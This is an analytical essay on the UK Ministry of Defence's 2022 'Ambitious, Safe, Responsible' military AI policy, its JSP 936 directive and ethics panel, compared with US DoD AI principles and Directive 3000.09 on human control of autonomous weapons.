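# The UK's 2022 "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" Policy on Military AI and Its Allied Counterparts

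## The 2022 policy paper and the case it makes for military AI

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is a policy statement by the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) on how the British armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The MOD published it on 15 June 2022 alongside the much longer *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), and asks people to read the two together. The policy statement is thirteen pages long. Eight pages make the general case and set out which officials are responsible for what. Three annexes give five ethical principles, the membership of an advisory panel and the British position on autonomous weapons.

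The 2022 paper is policy rather than law, and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) says in it that the principles leave existing legal duties unchanged. It covers every use of AI "from battlespace to back office" and every stage of a system's life, from first design to disposal. In a written statement to Parliament, Jeremy Quin, then a defence minister, described it as a "robust controls framework" for all AI-enabled military capabilities (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2022). That description was generous, because the paper names principles and office-holders, and the detailed duties came only in November 2024, in an internal directive called JSP 936. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still starts its account of responsible AI from the 2022 principles.

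The MOD defines AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines do tasks normally needing human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data how to do them. This definition is broad. A diagram in the strategy includes rule engines and symbolic logic, both decades old, as AI alongside machine learning.

Most of the public argument is about autonomous weapons, a small part of that field. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The UK has not adopted this definition, but the MOD means much the same thing when it writes of weapons that "identify, select and attack targets".

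Any such weapon falls under international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. The MOD lists four core principles of this law. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids needless suffering. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This Article 36 review applies to weapons containing AI as it does to any others.

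In the strategy, the MOD aims to become, for its size, the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation in AI, and warns that it will otherwise fall behind allies and competitors. It wants to adopt AI "at pace and scale", support British AI companies and shape how other countries use the technology. The 2022 paper responds to concerns about the risks of this approach. Unless it deals with those risks, the MOD writes, it could lose public consent and chances to work with allies and industry, and so end up with less AI.

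### How the ministry wrote it

The principles came out of more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. The MOD ran it with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that worked on trustworthy uses of data and AI. The Centre's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) says the partners also wanted to hear from critics of defence. They held workshops in which people from universities, industry and defence imagined possible futures for military AI and worked out how a government might respond. They also tested the draft principles on hypothetical uses and on the life cycle of a typical system.

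The Centre and the MOD published slightly different texts. In the Centre's summary, the reliability principle requires systems to be demonstrably "safe" as well as reliable, robust and secure, and calls for regular monitoring and audit. The MOD's headline wording omits "safe" and the audits, although its explanation asks for regular testing. The MOD covers safety in a separate part of the paper, under its existing safety regime. That separation mattered for the panel that was supposed to scrutinise these matters.

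### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The Ministry of Defence set up the panel in 2021 to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge". At publication it had fifteen members. Five were from the ministry, including the chair, Laurence Lee, who was Second Permanent Secretary and one of its most senior civil servants. The ten outsiders included the international lawyer Dapo Akande, the military ethicists Peter Lee and David Whetham, the philosopher of technology Mariarosaria Taddeo and Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. Merel Ekelhof, an exchange officer at the US Department of Defense's Joint AI Center, attended in a personal capacity. Richard Moyes came from Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision that campaigns for legal limits on autonomous weapons.

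The panel was only advisory and had met three times when the paper came out. In the annex on membership, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) states that the panel had no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. This is candid, but it considerably weakens the claim of outside scrutiny. Moyes campaigns on autonomous weapons, and Ekelhof had been lead researcher on AI and autonomy at the UN's disarmament research institute. The panel therefore included experts on autonomous weapons, the hardest question in the field, but the MOD consulted them only on the principles.

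The Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel provided little scrutiny. One member told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that the panel had so far only commented on drafts, in 90-minute meetings that "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023), published by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, reports the testimony. The panel's weakness was partly its own choice. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022), from a meeting three weeks after the policy's launch, shows that most members preferred to stay an informal "community of expertise". They thought this protected their independence, and formal powers would have obliged them to declare interests in companies.

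Members pressed for openness, but the MOD refused for some time to publish minutes. In August 2023 Drone Wars UK published panel papers it had obtained under freedom of information law, along with a commentary, *MoD's timid approach to challenging ethical issues* (2023). The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that a month later, at the panel's sixth meeting, the chair said the ministry now wanted to publish minutes routinely. The eleventh meeting took place in December 2025, ten months after the tenth. In the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), officials discuss refreshing the 2022 policy, and members ask to meet more often. By autumn 2026 the MOD had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*.

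### The electricity argument

The reasoning that holds the 2022 paper together sits in a box on its second page. The Ministry of Defence borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called AI "the new electricity", and builds on it roughly like this:

1. AI is a general enabling technology, as electricity is.
2. People who plan a large system that will run on electricity start from what they want it to achieve. They do not start by debating whether the electricity makes it irresponsible.
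3. They deal with the dangers methodically in design, manufacture, use and disposal, even if this means changing how the system operates or paying for more research.
4. Limits that an organisation sets for itself at the outset risk being arbitrary and constraining, and fast-moving technology soon makes them out of date.
5. So the MOD should begin with ambition, and let processes that run across the department and through a system's whole life make the result safe and responsible.

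This is sensible for much of what the MOD calls AI. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help plan operations. The MOD says the engine cut planning time significantly and produced results as good as or better than the human team's. A rule written a few years earlier against AI in planning would have blocked the trial for no good reason. A category that includes both rule engines and missile defences is too broad for one limit set at the start. Refusing AI can also do harm, and the MOD argues that it might be wrong not to use a system that would produce a more ethical outcome.

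The comparison with electricity fits weapons poorly. Electricity powers whatever a designer has decided to build, but an AI system in a weapon may decide, or help to decide, what the weapon hits, and the law attaches its heaviest demands to that decision. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that the duties to verify that a target is military and to spare civilians call for human judgement about context, intent and likely outcomes. The MOD concedes in the box that there are "important differences" between AI and electricity but does not name them there. Two pages later, it includes several in a list of challenges for military AI. Systems may behave unpredictably in new surroundings or as they learn, and delegating decisions to them may open a "responsibility gap" between machine and commander.

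These differences also weaken the argument about process. Engineers can leave electrical safety to the design stage because they know how circuits behave and have settled ways of testing them. The MOD acknowledges that AI systems are hard to interpret and pose new problems for testing and certification, but adds that broadly this "is not a new challenge for the Department". Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, and six co-authors from research centres on AI governance and existential risk disagreed in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They wrote that existing safety regimes would often be insufficient for modern AI, and asked the MOD to commit to re-examining them. At the July 2022 meeting, members of the ethics panel similarly noted that small adaptations to Article 36 reviews might not be enough for systems that learn. In August 2023,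 more than a year after the MOD had chosen process over early limits, Drone Wars UK found that the ethical framework and guidelines were still in draft.

A process also restrains a project only if somebody in it can stop the project. The 2022 paper includes some ways to do this. If an Article 36 review finds that the law would forbid a weapon in all circumstances, the UK cannot lawfully use it. The Defence Safety Authority, an internal regulator, sets and enforces safety rules. "Duty holders", the people answerable for activities that could endanger life, should not accept responsibility for a system unless they are satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches its risks. The ethical checks are weaker. Each large branch of the MOD is to have an officer accountable for putting the principles into practice, but the ministry does not say that this officer can halt anything, and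 the panel cannot. Except for the legal review, which can begin while a weapon is still under study, much of this scrutiny takes effect late, when the money is already spent and refusal is expensive.

Ministers can also waive procedures easily, and doing so draws far less attention than breaking a public promise. Drone Wars UK reports that in 2026 ministers gave a £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Those exemptions do not necessarily cover legal or safety reviews.

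The MOD accepts that some concepts "may prove impossible to deliver in a safe and responsible manner", which leaves open the possibility of rejecting them. But it does not say who would declare a concept impossible, or on what evidence, and it says in the same passage that it would rather explore ambitious options than filter out ideas on the drawing board.

It is more awkward for the argument that the MOD itself sets an early limit. It rules out the whole class of weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", before anyone has designed one. The strategy also promises that British nuclear weapons will remain under human political control, however the UK uses AI in its strategic systems. The ministry evidently does not think these promises arbitrary or likely to become outdated. I suspect this is because they concern what must remain true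 of the result, whereas a ban on a particular technique would become obsolete as techniques changed.

 

That supports choosing early limits carefully but falls well short of showing that there should be none. Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022) cites as a precedent that governments control encryption and the nuclear, biological and chemical sciences, which all have civil and military uses, without stifling the underlying research.

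### First reactions

The people closest to the paper liked it best. In King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Whetham called the principles "a good foundation from which to build" but said much work remained to embed them in planning and practice. The trade body techUK welcomed the strategy in *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. At the July 2022 panel meeting, members heard that suppliers had received the launch well but that few people outside defence knew of it. One member thought the British position on autonomous weapons was cautious and therefore not world-leading. Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, who runs a consultancy, said policy was lagging behind practice.

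Whittlestone and colleagues were friendly critics who had commented on drafts of the strategy and worked with the MOD on managing risk. They especially welcomed the strategy's promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks", because they wanted armed forces to consider the unintended effects of their own increasingly powerful systems as well as misuse by adversaries. But they could not see how the MOD would spot such risks in practice, so they proposed a separate advisory panel of specialists, which they offered to support. They also asked for staff with expertise in AI safety and ethics, and for independent assurance of the people who own and oversee risks. They disagreed with the electricity argument on early limits. They accepted that case-by-case judgement was partly unavoidable, but thought the MOD should still set some red lines in advance.

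Campaigners asked for the same thing more bluntly. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, an initial reaction published by Article 36, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the recognition that there are limits to what machines should do. They also approved of the MOD's decision to drop an older definition of autonomy that focused on futuristic machines. But they complained that "context-appropriate human involvement" could mean almost anything, so the military was in effect telling the public "leave it to us". They also objected that ministers had held no public consultation, and the 18 months of talks with experts do not really answer that objection.

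According to UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, Lord Browne asked in the House of Lords on 21 June for the defence secretary or the prime minister to explain to Parliament how they would carry out the strategy. The harshest criticism came in December, when Drone Wars UK called the MOD's approach "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment" and accused it of treating ethics as a formality that it could cite whenever anyone challenged its use of AI. That accusation about motive seems too harsh, because the panel's records show that officials and members were already arguing in July about training, checklists and who should answer for a system at each stage, although they had not yet settled any of these questions.

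## The five ethical principles and their American counterparts

The MOD chose process over early limits, and the first annex of its 2022 paper sets the standard for that process in five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The US Department of Defense (DoD) had adopted its own five principles on 24 February 2020, four months after the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed a draft. Under these principles, the DoD's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

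| Subject | MOD, 2022 | DoD, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on people | Human-centricity: assess and consider a system's good and bad effects on humans throughout its life | No counterpart |
| Who answers for the system | Responsibility: clearly establish human responsibility and accountability for outcomes, and define how humans exercise control throughout the system's life | Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI |
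| Knowledge of the system | Understanding: relevant people appropriately understand the system and its outputs, and designers build in ways for them to do so | Traceable: relevant personnel appropriately understand the technology and its development and operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation |
| Bias | Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible proactively reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias or harm, at first release and as the system learns, changes or moves to a new use | Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
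| Performance | Reliability: systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life |
| Stopping the system | No separate principle | Governable: systems do their intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and let people disengage or deactivate them if they misbehave |

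The Ministry of Defence adds detail to these definitions in the annex. Under the responsibility principle, it wants clear ownership of every element of a system, including parts built by outside suppliers. Under the understanding principle, officials must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people formally accountable for it, who in effect decide how much explanation is enough.

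Human-centricity is the most unusual of the ten principles. The MOD says it must treat everyone its AI affects with respect, expressly including "targets of military action". The DoD has no such principle. The Defense Innovation Board's draft principle on equity had covered bias that would inadvertently harm people, but the DoD dropped the mention of harm from the final version.

Lawful targets probably gain little from the British wording. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) qualifies the principle with military necessity, and its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) later distinguished harmful effects from intended military effects. Lawfully killing an enemy soldier would therefore not count against a system. The principle offers more to people whom the AI might wrongly identify as targets, because the project team has to consider them from the start.

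The DoD goes further than the MOD on stopping a system, because its governable principle requires engineers to build in a way to disengage or deactivate it. The British responsibility principle calls for defined means of human control, which could include an off switch, though the MOD does not say so. JSP 936 comes closer by requiring the MOD to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, until officials at the right level have reviewed it. This assumes that somebody can stop the system, but the duty applies once something has gone wrong, whereas the DoD requires engineers to design in the ability to stop it.

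### A satellite-image tool under both lists

JSP 936 covers object-detection software, such as an AI tool that marks possible missile launchers in satellite images, with an analyst checking each mark before anyone acts on it.

To satisfy human-centricity, the British team would list everyone the tool could affect, from the analysts to a family living beside a flagged vehicle and the crew of a real launcher. Making fewer mistakes than tired analysts could count in the tool's favour. For responsibility, the team would establish who answers for the training images, who accepted the tool into service and who decides what happens after a flag. Analysts would need to know, for example, that the developers never tested the tool on snow. The team would also check whether the tool confuses lorries with launchers more often in regions that the training images barely cover. It would have to show that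 the tool is accurate enough in the conditions where it will work, and that decoys or tampered data do not easily fool it.

An American team would do much of the same work under different headings. The DoD is more explicit about records, so the team would document where the images came from and how it used them. It would also have to define the tool's use. If commanders began to send flags straight to a target list, the DoD would have to test the tool for that new use. Under the "governable" principle, the team would need to notice when the flags became erratic and be able to switch the tool off.

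The principles start to conflict when the team decides how confident the tool must be before it flags something. In an invented example, an area contains ten launchers and thousands of lorries. A strict setting flags seven launchers and 20 lorries, while a looser one flags nine launchers and 200 lorries. The looser setting misses fewer threats, which matters for reliability and for the lives of troops within range. But only about one in 23 of its flags is a real launcher, compared with about one in four on the strict setting. This puts more civilians at risk of misidentification, and overworked analysts may start approving flags without checking them properly. Neither list ranks its principles, so the lists don't determine which setting to use.

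Training data raise a similar problem. JSP 936 recommends data that take account of real-world distributions, but also "balanced" data, which may mean adding examples of rare objects so that the model learns to recognise them. If launchers, which are rare, are too common in the training data, the model may wrongly flag more lorries as launchers unless the engineers correct for this.

The MOD does take a side on one conflict, favouring performance over explanation. It accepts that nobody may be able to explain why a model made a particular decision, and says that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Thorough testing then takes the place of an explanation. That is reasonable for the satellite tool, because an analyst can compare its flags with the image, but much less reasonable where nobody has time to check.

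Switching off a faulty tool in the middle of an operation also carries a risk, because American analysts would go back to searching by hand and might miss launchers that the tool would have found.

### How JSP 936 gives the British principles force

The MOD expects such conflicts. JSP 936 says that teams will "almost always" have to balance the principles against each other, and lays down a procedure for doing so. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice.

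A team must assess ethical risk at the outset and again whenever a change in the project alters the risk. It rates the risk by combining impact with likelihood, and the rating determines who has to approve the project:

- Minor and moderate risks stay within the branch of the MOD that runs the project.
- Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
- Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

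AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious applications. Teams must refer these to the MOD's AI policy unit when the ethical risk is high enough to need a decision at the most senior level.

This procedure relies on the rating for residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A team that is too optimistic about its safeguards could therefore give a dangerous project a low rating and keep it away from senior officials. Somebody outside the team needs to check the rating, but the MOD recommends independent ethics assurance without requiring it, and only for large projects, projects with significant ethical risk, and teams that regularly produce AI.

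Each major branch must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that the branch has proper assurance for its AI and identifies and manages the risks of trading ethics against military effectiveness. When a system moves from developers to users, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. Each year, the branch's executive board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of ethical assurance with auditable evidence.

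The directive requires the MOD to halt development or deployment if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and not to adopt AI where the problems of assuring it create too much risk. But it does not specify who gives the order to stop a project.

The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that suppliers face the same standard as the MOD's own developers (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). MOD teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence, justify their confidence in third-party software and trace the origin of their data. The MOD uses weaker wording for contracts, where teams "should" consider long-term access to data, algorithms and models, and ownership of them.

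The directive allows a good deal of flexibility. The MOD calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" in its covering note, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the risk assessment is, because the toolkit for it is in a second part of JSP 936. That part is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an ethics training tool made with the MOD's research laboratory.

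### The record so far

The Ministry of Defence published the senior officers' first findings in *Laying the Groundwork* in October 2025. Seventeen bodies had nominated an officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy, the UK Hydrographic Office and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. The ministry describes its progress as "formative". The most significant challenge across all the officers' statements was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff.

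The report contains few other figures. The MOD does not say how many AI systems it has, how many fell into each risk category, or whether anybody refused or halted one. It concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity, but it bases this on the branches' self-reports. A count of refusals, with reasons, would be far better evidence that the process can restrain a project.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 study by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the requirements of the directive, JSP 936. These include whether the evidence and argument for a system are adequate, how to manage that evidence, how people interact with AI, and ethics, according to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary from PulseAugur. The study found JSP 936 a sound foundation that still needs better methods,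 guidance and organisational skills. Because the study reviewed the requirements rather than projects, it shows where teams are likely to struggle, not how often they have failed. Some guidance is now available. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook from the Defence AI Centre, the MOD's technical hub for AI, that takes practitioners through their duties over a system's life.

The gap is easiest to see in contracts. JSP 936 obliges the MOD to monitor AI "at an appropriate rate" in use and to keep assuring it after changes. In *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Di Cooke finds that neither duty has yet become a concrete contract term. The satellite tool could test well and then fail six months later if an enemy changes its camouflage. Unless the contract pays for monitoring and retraining, the MOD may not notice the decline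 or be able to correct it.

The MOD also wrote its standard contract conditions on intellectual property for patents, designs and technical documents, rather than for training data or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Cooke recommends funded monitoring throughout a system's life and agreed conditions that trigger a decision on retraining. She also wants a neutral third party to hold copies of models and data in case a supplier fails or refuses access. These sensible proposals are becoming urgent because the MOD has had a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI since April 2026. Previously, contracts worth more than £20 million took 6.5 years on average.

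Testing has improved somewhat. The Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. It lets the MOD evaluate models in realistic missions, with varied inputs and adversarial conditions, before buying them. But CSIS describes it as a pilot that has not been made permanent, and there is no set process for using its results in monitoring once a system is in service. Overall oversight was still "fragmented" in May, according to a techUK article (2026), with no single approved framework for models.

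Meanwhile, the UK Ministry of Defence's leaders were asking for speed. In a 10 June letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they urged people to "be bold" and move away from scepticism about AI. They gave the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which ministers have exempted from some standard controls, four areas to work on: combining intelligence with AI, understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating planning, and operating swarms of uncrewed systems. The satellite tool would fit the first area well. The leaders say they will apply AI responsibly and ethically, but mention neither JSP 936 nor the five principles.

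They promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and said they would "develop" the legal and ethical framework, but did not say what would change. The 2022 principles and JSP 936 appear to have remained unchanged through 2026. CSIS, writing after the April reforms, still treats the November 2024 duties as current. The MOD had promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

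That month, a freedom of information request revealed that the MOD does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Under JSP 936, staff must label documents and images made with AI, although the MOD exempts common office tools where the risk is low. The MOD evidently has no easy way to check centrally whether staff follow this rule, though the finding does not prove that they have broken it.

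*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called in October for mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. On paper, JSP 936 already makes testing mandatory, requiring teams to verify a system across the whole range of conditions for which they designed it. Transparency is the bigger gap, since the public cannot see whether teams have done this.

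### What remains of the American principles

The DoD moved to implementation sooner than the MOD. In June 2022, the same month as the British paper, it published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which assigned tasks to particular offices. The plan covered governance, trust among those who use AI in combat, acquisition, requirements, the workforce, and work with allies, industry and universities. The MOD had no comparable set of detailed duties until it issued JSP 936 more than two years later.

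In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, changed course in a series of memoranda. In the main one, an AI strategy dated 9 January, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. He wanted models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment (AI not fully behaving as its makers intend). On responsible AI, he called for "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism".

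Such a term prevents a supplier from prohibiting any lawful use. The maker of the satellite tool, for example, could not reserve it for analysts and forbid its use in automated targeting if that use was lawful. The DoD's own principles are separate, because they bind the department rather than its suppliers. But the term removes an outside check and leaves the department to apply both the law and the principles to itself.

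The next month, Anthropic, whose AI the US military was using across its operations, said that current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* treats this as a failure of assurance, since the military had no independent way to evaluate the system and the two sides had no shared basis for settling the question. That diagnosis is fair as far as reliability goes, but better tests would not have settled who should decide how the military uses a model.

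Hegseth did not expressly revoke the 2020 principles in the January strategy, and Directive 3000.09, the DoD's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them. All five therefore seem to have survived the memoranda as formal policy, though with much less support from senior leaders. The offices have changed more than the principles. The Joint AI Center, which once led this work, became part of a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the DoD's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting system and finds that they cover AI testing explicitly only in combination with that office's supplementary guidance. The core rules on testing do not fully include what AI needs, so in practice the reliable principle depends heavily on this guidance.

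American practice also affects the British principles because the UK relies on US technology, as Cole and Wilkinson point out. The MOD's leaders promised in their June letter to seek access to the most advanced US models. Before the MOD uses foreign AI, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets the 2022 policy, and somebody must provide a statement of ethical assurance. The officer may need evidence about the people affected, bias and human control that a supplier working to "any lawful use" terms has never had to produce.

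## Human control of weapons in British policy and in Directive 3000.09

The MOD's five principles apply to all military AI, but weapons that choose their own targets must also have what the ministry calls "context-appropriate human involvement". In the United States, Directive 3000.09 similarly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both governments say their requirement does not mean that a person must approve every attack.

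### What the two standards mean

The British standard allows people to supervise a weapon in real time or to control it beforehand by setting its operating parameters, such as the area where it can fire and the kinds of object it can fire at. The UK Government explained in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that the context includes the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risk that it will not behave as intended. A battle at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a city. "Human involvement" covers every point in a system's life at which qualified and authorised people use their judgement to direct or limit it, from testing before the weapon enters service to investigations after an attack.

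An engineer who restricted the weapon's targets five years before a battle therefore contributes to human involvement in its use, but cannot know that a bus full of evacuees has just stopped beside a tank. The government would presumably answer that commanders supply this knowledge, and it lists targeting procedures and monitoring during use among its layers of control. It does not say how much of the human involvement must happen close to the time of the attack.

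The DoD also wants flexibility. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service quotes this passage in its *Defense Primer* (2026) and adds that judgment does not require manual control. People have to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it or pick each target.

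The British government has partly adopted the rival phrase "meaningful human control", treating such control as the aim and context-appropriate involvement as the means. The DoD's directive does not use the phrase. Switching phrases might not make the policies much clearer, since Lushenko, an expert interviewed by Small Wars Journal, regards both "meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment" as open to interpretation.

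"A human in the loop" is much narrower. It means that a person selects the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that the weapon then attacks. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets while a person watches and can stop it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that "human in the loop" never appears in DoD policy, and the revised directive does not contain it either. In June 2026 even a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong, because the directive sets out how weapons that select targets by themselves can be approved.

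### The promise in Annex C

In Annex C of the 2022 paper, the Ministry of Defence states that the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them", but it does not define "fully autonomous". The preceding sentence describes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, so the natural reading is that the term refers to such weapons.

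On that reading, the promise is close to circular, because the MOD decides case by case how much human involvement is appropriate, and preset limits can be enough. A weapon that searched for targets on its own for an hour, within limits the MOD considered adequate, would not count as fully autonomous, so the promise would not cover it.

The annex still commits the government to opposing the creation and use of weapons without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, whoever builds them. The MOD argues that using such weapons could not satisfy international humanitarian law. A later government would find this stated legal view harder to abandon than an intention, which it could drop quietly. The MOD also says that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable" and makes teams of people and machines its default.

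### The American procedure

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. According to the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the core of the policy stayed the same.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may find and track targets and time the shot itself. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not.

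The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, or systems that are not weapons. For the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers, the DoD must run realistic tests against adaptive adversaries and look for unanticipated behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request more operator input. Trained operators need a clear way to switch functions on and off. After the initial operational tests, changes to a system trigger further testing.

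These duties aim at acceptable risk. The DoD explains that minimising failures means cutting unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, limits attacks in time and space and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials require test results, trained operators, a way to monitor the weapon in use and a completed legal review. Formal development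 starts only after early design work, so a team can build a good deal before senior officials have to review it.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at objects to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
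- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which might include jamming a drone.

An automatic gun that fires at people therefore needs senior approval even if it only guards a base. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but recent legislation requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

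Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any class of weapon. The DoD may field a weapon that finds and kills people without human supervision if the reviewing officials approve it. If they refuse, their decision applies only to that system, and another team may propose a similar one.

The UK has declared a limit on autonomy in weapons but has not published a procedure for judging systems against it. Directive 3000.09 gives the US a procedure for reviewing autonomy but sets no limit. The Ministry of Defence says only that it will decide what human involvement is necessary "similarly systematically" to its legal reviews. Under JSP 936, issued since then, the riskiest AI projects go to senior officials, but they are selected for their ethical risk rather than their autonomy.

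The Article 36 review partly fills the gap. It is a legal duty, so ministers cannot waive it for urgency as the Deputy Secretary can waive a senior review, and it can start earlier. Reviewers can also find a weapon lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, which suits autonomous weapons. But a weapon could pass this legal test and still leave people with less control than the MOD thinks wise or ethical, and outsiders have no published test for judging that part of the decision.

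### A ship, a loitering munition and a list of targets

The MOD gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. Its defences may have to detect a missile and open fire faster than a person could react, so the ship could be lost if a person had to supervise them in real time. People instead exercise control by deciding when to switch the system on and what it may treat as a threat, which meets the British standard.

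In the US, the same system would probably be exempt from senior review because it is operator-supervised and defends a crewed platform, though it would still need testing and a legal review. "Operator-supervised" means that an operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It is doubtful that the system qualifies if it fires too quickly for anyone to prevent a mistaken first shot at, say, an airliner. A sensible designer would make it delay firing at anything that flies like an airliner, so that the operator has time to intervene.

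The standards differ on loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack. Suppose a commander sends one to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten square kilometres over the next hour. Nobody has selected a particular tank, and a model of tank is not a specific target group, so the Americans would class the munition as autonomous. No exemption covers it, so it needs senior approval before development and again before fielding. If the commander instead sends it against one known formation, using tactics that make it likely to detect only those tanks, it could count as semi-autonomous and not need senior approval.

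British officials could accept the hour, the area and the target model as operating parameters and conclude that the munition has enough human involvement. That may be right over an empty desert, but a decision made an hour earlier is much less reliable over a town, where civilians move around and soldiers park beside houses. The British government recognises this difference but has published no threshold for area, duration or civilian presence. The United States has no fixed threshold either, but it requires three named officials to sign that the limits are adequate.

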